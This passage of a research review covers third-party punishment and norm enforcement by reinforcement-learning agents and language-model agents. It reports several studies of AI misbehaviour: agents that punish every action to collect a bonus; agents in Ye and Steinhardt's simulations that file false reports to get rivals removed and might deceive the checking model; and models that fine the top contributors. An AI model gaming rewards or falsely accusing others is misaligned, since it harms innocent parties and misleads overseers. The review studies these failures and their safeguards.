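Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two environments. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone does better if the group concentrates on one colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In a version of the game Clean Up, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour shows what work it has done recently, so others can recognise a free-rider on sight.

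Groups with the classifier earned more than groups of otherwise similar agents in both environments. These earnings include losses from punishment and exclude the bonus. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour came to occupy more than half of the berry sites on average. Agents fired about as often as before in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished.

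Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. When agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who did not, their classifiers learned this pattern and the bonus reinforced it. The mechanism amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears first, so it can entrench a poor norm as well as a good one.

Two further tests in Clean Up show that the results depend on how the classifier is trained. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after a fixed number of steps. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that stray shots at cooperative agents may have trained the classifier to recommend punishing cooperation, or that it may have lost the ability to recognise an offence that had become rare. In the other test, each classifier learned only from punishments that its own agent had observed.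 Earnings were still higher than without a classifier, but lower than with the full public record.

### Where the motive comes from

In the 2004 game, a third party paid to punish and got nothing back. In the berry game, punishing an offender brings a net gain, and in Vinitsky and colleagues' environments it earns a bonus. These simulations show how agents learn to enforce norms when they have a motive to, but they don't explain why anyone would punish at a loss.

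Köster and colleagues deliberately gave agents a reward for punishing because they wanted to study how agents learn to enforce and comply with norms, separately from how norms arise. The reward can represent an inner drive to punish or a material gain. In medieval Iceland, for example, an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful, and ordinary citizens could then take an outlaw's property without fear of reprisal. A large penalty for firing keeps agents from punishing indiscriminately. The researchers acknowledge that they "have not shown proof that punishment will evolve".

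They also suggest that the reward might have come from victims repaying those who helped them retaliate, or from groups punishing members who failed to punish. The third parties in Kamei, Sharma and Walker's British experiment had the second kind of selfish reason to punish. Köster and colleagues expect that if failing to punish also marked an agent, the others would learn to punish that too, but they did not test this.

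Vinitsky and colleagues assume that both people and artificial agents have an inner motivation to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. They base this assumption partly on a 2004 review by Fehr and Fischbacher. Because the assumption comes from research on people, the success of the simulations is not independent evidence for it.

More recent work has tried to do without the bonus. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call it unrealistic to reward agents directly for punishing. They tested a version of the classifier agent, which they attribute to a later paper by Yaman and colleagues, in a two-player coin-collecting game. Both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins. Human dictators seem to have feared that paid punishers would behave similarly. The mark in the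 berry game guards against such indiscriminate punishment because the experimenters guarantee that it identifies a real offender, but there is no such guarantee for a classifier that learns from the agents' own punishments.

When Tang and colleagues gave standard learning agents a punishing action without a bonus, the agents failed to use it effectively in any of four games.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, each agent first learns which actions by others reduce its own reward. It then punishes those actions according to a fixed rule, more heavily when they do more harm and less often when earlier punishment has failed to reduce them. In the main experiments, the punisher loses as much reward as the agent it fines. These agents earned more in total than the alternatives in all four games. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detector of harmful actions with an untrained one, total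 reward in the coin game fell from 24.6 to 0.01.

Their mathematical analysis shows what the fixed rule leaves out. Five players each decide whether to contribute one point to a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 3/5 of a point and avoids a fine F from each of the other four players, so contributing is better by

3/5 − 1 + 4F = 4F − 0.4,

which is positive when F exceeds 0.1. The cost of punishing others does not appear, because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. In the experiments the cost did matter when fines were small. A fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, whereas fines of 0.3 or more worked at every cost tested, up to 1.4. But the agents never choose whether to pay. They also punish harm to themselves, which makes them more like Fehr and Fischbacher's victims than their bystanders.

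Other researchers have returned to theory or used language models as agents. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) treats the berry game and the classifier agent as the start of an empirical tradition, and develops an evolutionary theory of norms to go with it. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, 2025) uses agents built on language models and adds punishment for those who fail to punish. Sarkar and colleagues also use language models, but as newcomers who must work out which norms an established group already enforces.

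## Experiments with language models

A reinforcement-learning agent has to discover how to punish by trial and error, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains many accounts of wrongdoers being punished and probably includes Fehr and Fischbacher's paper. Researchers have tested these models as punishers who witness an unfair act, as newcomers who must work out what a group forbids, and as enforcers who report violations.

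### The punisher

In *Outraged AI* (October 2025), Liu, Dai and colleagues adapted the 2004 game and had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 model agents play the same 60 rounds. In each round, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them divided the points, keeping between 15 and 20. The third party had ten points and could either accept the division or wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up between zero and nine points. Participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after seeing the division and again after deciding.

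The agents came from four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of a different human participant in its prompt, so the thousands of agents are variations on four models, not independent subjects. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are much older than the leading models now in use.

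People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people did. At an average division and price, their odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5, 45 times for R1, and higher still for V3. The models punished far more often at a split of 16 to 14 than at an equal split, but their rate of punishment hardly changed as the inequality grew further. A divider who kept 16 points, one more than half, was therefore likely to lose them all.

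The price of punishing also affected the language models' decisions less than people's. Liu and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each decision from the division, the price and the two emotion ratings. Price accounted for 31% of the predictive weight for people and between 11% and 28% for the language models, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. For the reasoning models, the best predictor was how unpleasant the agent had rated its feelings. As the price rose, reported emotion influenced people's decisions less and the reasoning models' decisions more.

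A second experiment removed the ratings from the models' prompts and from some of the rounds played by 76 people. Asking for ratings roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish. It had a similar effect on o3-mini and a larger one on the other three models. Answering arithmetic questions on the same kind of grid did not make people punish more. Liu and colleagues infer that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written that an unfair split feels terrible, punishing is more consistent with what it wrote. Everyone in the main study gave ratings, and ratings affected most of the models more than people, so part of the gap between models and people must come from asking for ratings.

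In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran a third-party punishment test without ratings or personas. The model and two other players start with 100 points each. One of those two players takes points from the other, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. The model can then give up six points to remove 30 from the taker, which cancels the gain. In a separate test, the model is the victim. It has given its partner 50 points, which the experimenters doubled, and the partner has given nothing back. The model can again give up six points to remove 30 from the partner. Each model played each game 100 times.

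| Model | Punished as bystander | Punished as victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 |

None of the six models, which are also old now, punished more often as a victim than as a bystander, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher's human victims punished much more than bystanders. However, the models' victim and bystander tests differed in more than the model's role. One involved taking from someone and the other involved failing to give, and taking may look worse.

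Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning makes models less cooperative and less willing to enforce norms. Their evidence on cooperation is consistent, but reasoning reduced bystander punishment only in the OpenAI and Google models. Bystander punishment increased slightly in DeepSeek's, and it also increased in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its reasoning mode was on. In Liu and colleagues' data, by contrast, the reasoning model punished less than the non-reasoning model in both the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs.

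The price of punishing may explain much of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models were more sensitive to price than the other models were, and punishing in their experiments cost an average of 45% of the third party's points. Li and Shirado charged 6%, which a model might pay every time even if it weighs costs carefully. The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. Liu and colleagues compared o3-mini with the much older GPT-3.5, so their OpenAI result may reflect a year of other improvements as well as reasoning. Both papers support, at most, the conclusion that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to cost, and that its effect on punishment depends on the price and the model family.

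Personas also affect how agents behave. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used GPT-4o to simulate Jordan and colleagues' study of whether punishers earn trust. Without personas, the agents punished selfishness every time. With personas and a prompt to consider what kind of person their partner was, agents entrusted 9 percentage points more to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers returned 10 points more than non-punishers did. Both differences were in the same direction as those in the human study.

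Cross and colleagues then told some agents that their future partner would never learn of their decision. Punishment fell from 64.8% to 48.9%, and the researchers use the difference to predict how much human punishment depends on reputation. But the experimenters' personas largely determined how many agents punished. Kurzban and colleagues had also published a similar drop among real people in 2007, and GPT-4o may have learned from that work.

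Models also seem to expect too much punishment from others. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would react to 450 everyday violations, and put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models. These were the latest in their families at the time, but newer ones have since appeared. People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, compared with 22% for close friends and relatives. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with people fell from about 0.8 for close friends and relatives to 0.48 for strangers, who most resemble the third party in the 2004 game.

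Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, and that later training may reward decisive answers. Either could also help explain why models in the punishment games treat a slightly unequal split almost like a very unequal one. The true error may be larger than the measured one, because people also tend to overestimate how much others punish.

### What a point costs a model

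A third party in Zurich who spent 14 points went home with 4.20 francs less. In the reinforcement-learning simulations, paying a fee and getting nothing in return made an agent less likely to pay again. In Liu and colleagues' experiment and Li and Shirado's, the fee is only a number in the prompt, and paying it does not change the language model. The number can still affect the model's answer, because the model has learned how people write and reason about costs. But a model that pays the fee has not shown strong reciprocity, which requires a net cost to oneself.

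Liu and colleagues paid people 0.01 yuan per point, so even the highest price was little more than one US cent. That price still deterred people, which means low stakes alone do not explain why models care less about price than people do.

Models may also spend points on punishment without upholding any norm. Two papers tested them in public goods games, in which group members contribute to a shared pool and can then pay to fine one another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the more a model spent on fines, the further contributions fell (rank correlation −0.84 across 11 models). Two models never bought a fine, and their contributions did not change. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models often fined the members who had contributed most. They did so from the first round, when there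 were no earlier fines to avenge, and the wording of the penalty did not explain it. One larger model aimed its fines at low contributors. The players in these games are not third parties, because they have a stake in the pool, but the results show that a model's willingness to pay for fines is poor evidence that it will enforce cooperation.

### The newcomer

The punishment games involve standards of fairness that models have already learned, but an agent that joins a workplace or an online community will meet unwritten norms. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that developers cannot specify all such norms in advance, because norms have gaps and keep changing. They say agents need normative competence, defined as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them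 to particular behaviours and adjust future actions.

One of their examples is an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. It might read accusations on social media that a supplier has not paid its taxes, or learn that a lower court has found the supplier guilty. A local official might urge the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. The agent has to predict which of these the community would accept as grounds for refusing to buy from a supplier.

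Hadfield and her co-authors also propose that AI agents take part in third-party punishment, for instance by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. Companies obey the law partly because they fear losing customers and partners. If AI agents that ignored violations replaced many of these customers and partners, companies would have less reason to obey.

The essay doesn't settle why people punish when doing so leaves them worse off. It suggests that they may have an innate taste for punishing, fear being punished if they don't, or want to signal support for an order that benefits them. If the supplier-choosing agent turns down the cheapest supplier on principle, however, most of the cost would fall on the retailer, which therefore has a reason to prefer an agent that does not punish.

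Hadfield later worked with Wynn, Satija and colleagues on *Reading the Room* (October 2026), which tested normative competence directly. They placed a newcomer (Gemma 3 4B) in a debate with two established members (GPT-5 nano) about difficult multiple-choice questions. Both models are small and far weaker than the best now available. Reading the members' reasoning helps the newcomer answer correctly, but the members share it only if the newcomer's last message followed their norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

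The group used 48 arbitrary norms so that the newcomer could not rely on what it had learned in training. The norms had no value of their own, like silly rules. One required a smiley face in every message, and another replaced "therefore" with the invented word "plok". The newcomer watched the members at first and gradually took part more over the course of 50 questions.

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates failed to learn the norms, and even a Claude Sonnet model mostly failed in this condition. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules, in which a language model revises the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

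- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal.
- Theory of Mind keeps track of what each member appears to believe and expect.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Those running on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for those on Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. Norms that required using a word an exact number of times were much harder to follow (17%) than those that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase (61%). Direct Edit did best overall, at 61%, although it neither states a rule nor checks which messages were refused. Some of the improvement may also have come from hints. Infer + Edit and Contrastive were told that members follow a hidden norm and respond unhelpfully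 to anyone who breaks it, whereas the newcomer with only a memory had to infer what the silence meant.

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. The transcripts contained enough information to distinguish these habits from the norm, because a habit cannot be the norm if another member goes without it and is never refused. Newcomers copied the habits anyway, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module concluded that every message also needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Modules designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat less.

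Young children copy pointless actions too, but they do so less when copying makes them worse off. To test whether models would also become more selective, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit, but they kept copying, and both their answers and their compliance with the norm got worse. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both measures fell by more than half. A model that is better at following norms is therefore not necessarily better at recognising which behaviour the group enforces. If such a model became an enforcer, it might punish people for omitting habits that the group does not enforce.

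### The enforcer

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt avoided that difficulty by telling agents the norms, then tested whether the agents would enforce them honestly. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. Half were well-behaved. The rest had either been trained further on unrelated bad examples, such as poor medical advice, or been prompted to win at all costs. The main experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B, with GPT-OSS-120B as a check. Both models date from 2025 and have since been surpassed.

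Agents could report one another, and in the simplest version the platform removed any agent named in a report, which ended that agent's earnings. Some agents filed false reports against competitors. When the bad agents were those with the unrelated training, well-behaved agents disappeared from the marketing and chatbot simulations almost as fast as the bad ones. In the fishery, agents with that training mostly reported real violations.

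Ye and Steinhardt attribute the contrast to incentives. Overfishing leaves less for everyone, so the reporter is partly a victim and gains by naming the right culprit. A marketer gains when any rival is removed, whether innocent or guilty.

The platform could have a small language model check each report, but a false reporter would then lose nothing by trying again. Removing everyone who files a false report is harsh on honest mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt instead give each agent a reliability score. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false, the score is

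(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to a total against the accused, and checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from an agent with a clean record is therefore enough to trigger a check, while agents with low scores need others to report the same agent.

This simple score is too forgiving of agents that mix valid and false reports. An agent with ten of each still scores 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt make each false report count more than the one before by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). If k is 3, one false report cuts the score from 2/3 to 1/3, and six valid reports are needed to restore it. A second false report before any recovery cuts the score to 1/6, and 18 valid reports are then needed to return it to 2/3. An agent with ten valid and ten false reports scores 0.07.

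At the same rate of correct removals, their best method had half the rate of wrongful removals of the version that acted on every report. The table covers the simulations in which the bad agents had the unrelated training. It shows how well each method separated violators from well-behaved agents, where 1 is no better than chance:

| Response to reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
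| Remove the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The simple score worked best in the fishery, where most reports were accurate anyway. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. These figures depend on another language model's judgement of who had broken the norms. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a sophisticated agent might try to deceive the model that checks reports.

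The results support a limited version of the proposal that AI agents should help enforce norms. Agents were useful as witnesses when a platform checked their reports and tracked false ones, but unsafe as judges when a single accusation could remove a competitor. Refusing to do business is closer to judging, because the agent imposes the sanction itself and there may be nobody to check its reasons. The refuser also loses a trading partner, whereas agents in these simulations lost nothing by reporting accurately. That loss might discourage agents from punishing the innocent, but it might equally discourage them from punishing at all.
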